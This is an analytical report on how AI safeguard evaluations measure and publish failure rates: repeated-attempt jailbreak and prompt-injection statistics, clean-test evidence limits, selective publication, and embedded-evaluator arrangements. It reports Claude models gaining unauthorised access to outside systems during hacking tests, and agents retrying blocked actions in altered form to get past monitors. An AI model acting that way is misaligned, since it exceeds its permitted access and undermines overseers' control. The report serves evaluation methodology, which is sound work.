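Other tests have measured success over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Opus 4.6, where the agent used a graphical interface. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The formula gives the following predictions if every target is equally vulnerable:

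| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

The predictions are too high because some targets resist almost every attempt while others fail after a few. If attempts are independent, the prediction for a given average success rate is highest when all targets are equally vulnerable, as the formula assumes. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who repeats the same attack, but one who learns from each failure can exceed it.

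Attack success rates after many attempts can be based on very few scenarios. With safeguards on, 57.1% of attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts, compared with 78.6% without them. These percentages could come from as few as 14 scenarios, with attacks succeeding in eight with safeguards and 11 without. If there were only 14, the apparent benefit of the safeguards comes from three scenarios and could easily be due to chance. VentureBeat also reports that attacks on the same model in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

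Whether to measure success over one attempt or many depends on the threat model. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page gets a new attempt whenever an agent reads the page. An attacker who needs access to a particular company's files may get only one attempt before somebody notices.

Repeated attempts also matter when there is no attacker. An overeager agent may retry a blocked action in a different form, and auto mode hands control to the user only after three blocks in a row. If each of three tries had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the classifier will often classify similar commands the same way, but a miss rate per action still understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

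### One response against the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons in which one attack was allowed many attempts and the other only one. In one earlier study, researchers tested Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They reported an 89% success rate on Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established attack, GCG. But for each harmful request, they sampled 392 responses with Generation Exploitation and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while they sampled only one response with GCG.

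A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The 89% and 31% figures measure different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is more effective.

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 original settings. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings. The success rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings made the output more random.

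More randomness spread the successes over more requests without making the average response more harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% for both a single response and the best of 49 responses. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the rate for a single response is the same, but the best of 49 succeeds almost every time. The experiment fell between these extremes. As randomness increased, many requests became less likely to succeed, but fewer had practically no chance.

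Chouldechova and colleagues then examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods in which each method had about 50 attempts per request, but the unmodified requests were tried only once, as a baseline. On a smaller Llama 2 model, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each with very random output, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Even so, most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model, which suggests that repeating the unmodified requests would have beaten many of them.

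If a developer reports single attempts on a safeguard and an outside tester reports the best of 50, the developer could publish a much lower rate than the tester, even from identical logs.

### What a clean test can prove

A test with no failures always gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a limit of 0.6% provides little reassurance if a harm would be unacceptable at 0.01%. Kaur, of the security company APIsec, calculates how strongly such a result favours one hypothesis about a model over another. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the most that a single result can shift the odds between the two hypotheses within a fixed testing budget.

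Suppose the model's harm rate is either *p*, which would be too high, or a fraction *r* of that, which would be acceptable. A clean run of *n* independent prompts multiplies the odds that the rate is too high by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ.

Kaur mostly sets *r* to 0.5, so that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. For a run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, the results are:

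| Unacceptable rate (*p*) | Effect of no failures | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

At 1%, the clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At 0.1%, the failure is the stronger evidence. The two are equal at roughly

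ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)],

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts.

At a 1% harm rate, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, and at 0.5% between two and three, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate, just as a clean run is. Kaur notes this reversal, which begins at about 0.27% for a test of this size. The first row therefore doesn't show that a clean run can outweigh a discovered failure. The calculation also concerns only how often harm occurs. One reproducible failure is enough to show that a model can produce a certain output, and no number of clean runs can rule that out.

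Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts that a clean test needs. To shift the odds by a factor of 1/*τ*, it is approximately

*n* = −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)].

| Goal of a clean test | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

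A test of practical size can therefore provide real evidence of safety for common harms but not for rare ones. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, a test that finds no failures cannot double the odds of safety for harms rarer than about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is that rare, but argues that for such harms developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

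Comparing two products takes more prompts than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each product. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. A developer and an outsider who test different products could therefore often be unable to tell whether the products are equally safe or one has twice the harm rate of the other.

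Applying the formula to the Trajectory Labs result confirms that the zero is weak evidence about auto mode's monitor. 720 independent failures would favour a monitor that halved the 0.09% success rate over one that did nothing by only 1.4 to 1.

Kaur's results assume that the trials are approximately independent and that one scoring rule applies throughout. A stricter judge counts more responses as harmful, which raises *p* and can make a category of harm easier to test. The results also apply only to the kind of prompts tested. When Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

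### Applying the result to adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker violates the assumption that trials are independent, because each attempt depends on the previous ones. Kaur therefore counts each whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts in it. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowledge of the first.

The harm rates then become two probabilities: *q*₁, that a campaign succeeds if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀, that it succeeds if the model is acceptably safe. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀). With *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 10%, one failed campaign divides those odds by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptably safe ones, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5.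 A method with a high attack success rate can therefore still be poor at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Estimating *q*₁ requires a reference model known to be unsafe, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently from the reference. Estimating *q*₀ requires a model already known to be acceptable. If a campaign can break every available product, the tester also has to decide what "acceptable" means, perhaps by setting a minimum effort that an attack must require.

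The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production-grade classifiers therefore cannot serve as *n* in the benchmark formula. For the earlier paid red-teaming of the prototype, the number of participants is a better starting point. None of the estimated 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If each worked separately, the upper limit on a similar participant's chance of finding one is 1.6%, or eight successes among 500 people. This limit applies to people with comparable skill who spend about 26 hours on the task.

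## Who gets access and what gets published

Developers and outside evaluators have different information, and both publish only some of their results. The published figures therefore depend on who could run each test and whether they chose to report the results.

### What developers can see

To estimate how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use, a tester needs a sample of real traffic, labels showing which cases were harmful, and records of known incidents. Developers have all of these, while outside testers usually have access only to the product.

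This access let Anthropic search its own transcripts for security incidents. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 session transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking abilities. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

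No outsider could have run that search. But even with the records, Anthropic's count was incomplete, and it noticed only because it was preparing to show the records to someone else.

Some safeguard failures are visible only to people with internal access. Anthropic itself disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers for biological weapons had not covered some of its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone testing the public product would have found the classifiers working normally.

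Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, even invited testers typically received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A test at that stage cannot show whether the company's monitors cover its own internal use of the model, which may have begun long before.

### How selection moves a number

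Developers decide which outside tests to commission and which results to quote. OpenAI, for example, judges which outside testers' findings are relevant to its system cards. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it includes them "where possible and relevant".

A developer can also publish everything and still choose what to emphasise. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its announcement reported the hours of testing that had found no universal jailbreak, while the much longer system card reported the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak.

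Unaffiliated testers select in the opposite direction, because a successful attack makes a paper or a news story and a failed one rarely does. Suppose 100 people each spend a week attacking the same safeguard, and each has a 3% chance of success. On average, three will succeed and publish. If only ten people tried and each had a 30% chance, readers would also see three reports on average. Published breaks show that a safeguard can fail, but readers can learn little from them about how hard it is to break without knowing how many attempts failed. Commissioned tests are often better in this respect. Anthropic, for instance, published an estimate of how many people took part in the paid red-teaming of its Constitutional Classifiers.

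Selection can shift a number even when every test is sound. Imagine a classifier that misses exactly 10% of harmful cases, and ten equally difficult test sets. Chance alone will make the ten results differ. If a developer quotes the lowest and an outsider publishes the highest, these are the figures they will report on average:

| Result reported (illustrative) | 100 cases per test | 1,000 cases per test |
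|---|---|---|
| Lowest of ten | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| One test chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| Highest of ten | 14.8% | 11.5% |

With 100 cases per test, the outsider's figure is more than twice the developer's, although both tested the same classifier and neither made an error. Larger tests shrink the difference to about three points.

The same arithmetic applies to a tester who tries ten attacks on 100 requests each and reports the best. If each attack has a true success rate of 10%, the best one's measured rate would average 14.8% on those requests but 10% on new ones. Reporting the best attack is reasonable, because a real attacker would use it too, but the tester should measure its success again on cases not used to choose it. CAISI set some tasks aside for this in its hijacking re-test.

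Larger samples do not make evaluations agree when their test sets differ in difficulty. In Waibl and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 missed a far larger share of harmful prompts about self-harm than about hacking. A tester who could choose either category could report either miss rate, however many prompts each contained. Testers have many such choices. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that designing the scenarios involved "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" (VentureBeat).

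Medicine shows how far selective publication can distort a body of evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator with what later appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials (51%) positive. Of the published trials, 94% appeared positive, mainly because companies and researchers had left most of the other 36 unpublished or presented them as successes. The comparison was possible because the regulator had a list of every trial, but nobody keeps an equivalent list of tests of AI safeguards.

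### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026 the two companies announced programmes that embed outside evaluators in their offices. These evaluators see more than outside testers usually do, and the companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot make all of its safety evidence public, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees have access comparable to that of Anthropic's staff, and that the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access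 and more limited rights to publish.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a narrower programme. It covers four organisations, which publish independently within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

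Their assignments differ considerably:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential condition.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff.
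- **METR** will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

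Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not learn whether the internal model behaves worse than the released ones.

| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication | What the evaluator can disclose about limits |
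|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, six staff | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed scope, six staff, four months | Can request redactions and decline to confirm employees' statements | How redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, six weeks | Can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and the effect |
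| Commissioned test reported by the developer | Agreed case by case | Developer chooses what to quote in its own account | Often not stated |

Auto mode's tests by Trajectory Labs and Apollo Research belong in the last row, because the published failure rates come from Anthropic's announcement.

Critics consider OpenAI's terms too restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to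 deepen the relationships over time.

### What redactions and withheld examples change

Redactions vary widely in how much they affect the reader. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out some details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, of METR, wrote that none of this affected its conclusions or tone.

Anthropic redacted much more a year later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust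 its interpretation of that evidence.

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its report on the subject. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's main indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number, but many readers would have assumed one well below two. A developer could describe a safeguard's miss rate in the same way.

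Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) address safeguards more directly in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

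The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples omitted from the public version led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report could therefore have agreed with METR about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much. Because the examples remain private, outsiders cannot judge how large the difference is.

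This review came out five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, but it was done under older ones that let the company veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, none of which altered a conclusion. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on the internal report and could not inspect the monitoring themselves.

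A developer's veto can affect the public record even when the developer doesn't block a particular review, because readers don't know how many other reviews went unpublished. Studies that let companies withdraw have a similar problem. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and decided which non-public information it could disclose. They had no right to approve the final report, but they could withdraw without METR revealing that they had. The companies that remain in such a report may therefore be the ones with the least to hide.

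### Whether funding shifts results

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, combined studies that had compared industry-funded trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other trials reported favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would. Industry-funded trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

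Standard checks of a trial's methods, such as how it assigned patients to treatments, did not explain the difference. A trial can pass those checks and still favour its sponsor if it compares a new drug with a weak alternative, or if the sponsor does not publish disappointing results.

That part of the finding probably carries over to AI safeguards. Even when a tester runs an evaluation flawlessly, the developer may have chosen the product version, the type of attack and the time available, and each of those choices can change the failure rate substantially. AI testers may have even more freedom than drug researchers, who usually have to define their main outcome in advance.

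The 1.27 figure cannot be used to correct a miss rate of 17% or 81.0%, because it compares how often trials were favourable, not how large an effect they reported. Independent tests of AI safeguards are also a poor neutral baseline, because unaffiliated researchers often set out to find failures. In the tests of auto mode, Anthropic paid for the prompt injection test that recorded no successes, while Rehberger, who named no funder, succeeded in most of his attempts. The attacks also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from funding. To isolate the effect of funding, paid and unpaid teams would have to test the same version of a product with the same freedom to choose attacks.

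Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for things other than payment. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it free usage and access to their models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next project has a reason to stay on good terms with it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, which weakens the company's comparison with the government examiners who work inside banks.

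METR's published verdicts are evidence against the strongest form of this criticism. In May 2026, METR concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These verdicts don't show whether METR would have been more critical of a company it did not depend on, but dependence has not prevented it from publishing unwelcome conclusions.

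### Finding, fixing and testing again

Developers and outside evaluators can reduce the gap between their results by working on the same failures, as Anthropic and Apollo Research did with auto mode. The two miss rates from that work are more comparable than most because one team measured both on the same set of attacks. The attacks that Apollo withheld show whether the fixes work beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

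The re-test is essential but does not always happen. METR staff have tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and METR's *Updates* report new vulnerabilities at both companies. OpenAI told METR that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim (Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026)).

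Cooperation also affects when the public learns of a failure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That protects users from attackers who would exploit an unfixed flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for advance notice of serious flaws where it is reasonably likely to reduce harm, while preserving Transluce's freedom to publish. Because of any such delay, the published failure rate may describe a version that no longer exists. The developer can then quote a lower rate for the current version, and readers will see two conflicting numbers unless each comes with a date and a version.

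A successful re-test covers only known weaknesses, as with the classifier Anthropic trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. This kind of work also requires the developer's consent, so it produces no evidence about companies that decline to take part. For their products, the public has to rely on the companies' own figures and on tests by people the companies did not invite.

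## What a comparable report would have to state

Readers can compare two failure rates only if both reports state the choices behind them, and AI test reports usually leave some out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The paper groups these results by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the groups lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Among the groups with results from several organisations, 51.9% had scores that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

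These figures cover AI testing in general, not only safeguards. Outside groups omit details too. When a developer and an outside group had both published results, the developers had reported 0.0% of the settings and the outside groups 16.6%.

### Guidance on testing safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
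2. List the safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders.

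An accompanying template turns these steps into specific questions. A developer that answered them would disclose its threat model and its layers of safeguards. But the steps allow many kinds of evidence, so two developers could both follow the guidance while one reports hours of red-teaming and the other a block rate.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might turn such evidence into an estimate of risk. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer then plots how many requests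 the model had fulfilled after a given amount of work.

Banning red-teamers' accounts would slow the main test, so the developer instead tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds the time an attacker would need to get around it to their total. A second team measures that time. Suppose a red-teamer fulfils five requests in 10 hours and would have triggered three bans, each of which would take an attacker four hours to get around. The curve would then show five requests fulfilled after 22 hours.

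The developer feeds these curves into a model that compares the risk with and without the AI assistant. This connects attacker effort to harm, which neither a total number of hours nor a block rate does alone. The model also needs estimates of how many people would attempt serious harm and how long they would persist, and these rest partly on expert judgement. The example covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would not apply to a well-funded team or an overeager agent. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible path that developers will need to adapt.

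Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers comparing systems define what they are measuring, choose estimands that would support the intended conclusion, and check that complying with each test prompt would be a failure. They also want testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, because the same judge may not be equally accurate across them. They cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models. They add that testers often cannot correct a mismatched comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs.

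OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) puts more emphasis on the attacker's resources and recommends that a report on safeguards describe the adversary, the safeguard settings, the attack strategy, the harness and the budget. For example, the UK AI Security Institute built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, and its experts found a universal jailbreak. In OpenAI's view, a test with simpler prompting would have supported only a narrower claim. OpenAI also warns that an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

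OpenAI's list of what future standards should require does not mention false positives, confidence intervals or funding. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends that they test safeguards on shared benchmarks, break the results down by type of biological risk, and report separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

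### Standards for related tests

Other standards contain useful rules but were written for different tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting how much a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. Developers must give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. If a model did the grading, they must say whether its grades were compared with those of people or other models. The checklist also covers what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. These details would help readers of a safeguard test, but the first version of STREAM covers only capability benchmarks, not red-teaming.

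*Best Practice* (2026) excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming and tests of AI agents, so it doesn't cover any test of auto mode. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

One of its rules would still carry over well to safeguards. The network advises evaluators always to score outputs the same way, but to standardise prompts as strictly as the test's purpose requires. Evaluators of safeguards would therefore use one judge for every product but let attackers tailor their attacks to each. Identical attacks would be easier to describe, but they could make a product look strong just because testers had developed them against another product.

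The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has a standard for independence called AEF-1. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by disclosing which configurations it tested, who funded the work and whether its access was insufficient. Funding can never depend on the result. Developers can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. These rules cover who controls a report but do not specify how to measure a miss rate.

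By February, CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, had released draft practices for automated benchmarks (NIST (2026)). In August, NIST was seeking comments on a broader evaluation framework meant to cover AI agents and other systems, according to the standards body ANSI (2026). A separate NIST programme tests submitted models on the same data with the same metrics, and keeps that data out of the models' training (ANSI (2026)). That would remove several causes of divergence, but a shared test's relevance to a safeguard would still depend on the cases it includes.

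### Legal requirements

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

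An appendix to the chapter requires model evaluations to be internally valid, relevant to real conditions and reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. It also requires testers' methods to match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories must also use independent external evaluators. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they are exempt only if they show that the model is as safe as one that already complies, or that they could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

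The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

These powers don't make the companies' numbers comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats still differ between companies because the rules leave them considerable discretion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that companies should have to disclose decisions such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those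 decisions visible but leave companies free to make them.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Among other things, they looked for a measurable threshold for how well safeguards must work once a model reaches a given level of risk. Without such a threshold, a regulator would struggle to show that a high miss rate broke the company's own commitment.

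As of December 2026, much of this guidance is voluntary or still in draft:

| Document | Status | Does it cover tests of safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute principles and template | Published, voluntary | Yes, for misuse |
| Example safety case (Clymer and colleagues) | Published May 2025 as an illustration | Yes, for misuse by novices |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Research recommendations, January 2026 | Yes, for attack success rates |
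| OpenAI playbook | Published May 2026, one developer's recommendations | Yes |
| GovAI common standard | Proposal | Yes, for biological misuse |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Version 1, August 2025, voluntary | No, capability benchmarks only |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Published July 2026, voluntary | No, explicitly excluded |
| AEF-1 (SecureBio) | Adopted by SecureBio, a forum member | Covers independence and disclosure, not metrics |
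| EU code of practice | Voluntary code, with the underlying law enforceable since August 2026 | In general terms |
| NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) | Second public draft, January 2025 | Deals with misuse risk in general |
| CAISI practices for automated benchmarks | Draft released for comment in early 2026 | No |
| NIST evaluation framework | Open for comment in August 2026 | General, including AI agents |

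### Rules from older fields

Medicine has long faced the problem of comparing error rates. STARD 2015 is a checklist of 30 items for reporting studies of diagnostic tests. Researchers must explain how they found their participants and whether they enrolled them consecutively, at random or by convenience. They must also report how severe the disease was in people who had it and what other conditions the rest had, which helps readers spot spectrum bias. They must also state whether they chose the test's cut-off in advance, give confidence intervals and describe the funders' role.

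STARD also requires a table that compares the test's results with the true diagnoses. The equivalent for an action monitor is a table that counts how many safe and unsafe actions were blocked and how many were allowed. Ji and colleagues' study of auto mode supplies all four counts from one workload. Anthropic's 17% miss rate and 0.4% false positive rate cannot be combined into such a table because they come from separate samples.

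ISO/IEC 30107-3 is an international standard for testing whether biometric systems detect fakes, such as a mask held up to a face scanner. Testers report a separate miss rate for each type of fake and use the highest as the summary figure. Suppose a fingerprint reader misses 2% of gelatine copies, 3% of silicone copies and 40% of printed copies. The summary figure is 40%, not the 15% average, because an attacker who knows these rates will use a printed copy.

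In Fomin's tests of two guard classifiers, LlamaGuard's worse result was 71.1%, on jailbreaks, and PromptGuard 2's was 63.3%, on direct requests. Under the biometric rule, PromptGuard 2 would rank as safer whatever the mix of cases. The rule is a sensible way to compare products that face a deliberate attacker, but it is less suited to overeager agents, which do not look for the monitor's weakest point. It also requires enough cases of each type, because a few chance misses in a tiny category could otherwise determine the result.

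The biometric standard also has separate measures for the part that detects fakes and for the full system, so testers have to state which they tested.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, rates the effort behind an attack. Evaluators assign points for the time it took, the attackers' expertise, their inside knowledge of the product, the access they needed and their equipment. The total places the attack in a band from "basic" to "beyond high".

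In the scheme's general method, an attack that takes up to a day gets no points for time, and an expert attacker adds six. The UK AI Security Institute's 7-hour universal jailbreak would score about six, or nine if its specialists had restricted information about the product. That jailbreak and the 10-minute one on an earlier system would both fall in the lowest band, which runs from zero to nine. AI testers would need finer divisions to capture this fortyfold increase in attack time. But scoring the factors separately is useful, because "7 hours" means little unless a report also states who the attackers were and what they knew.

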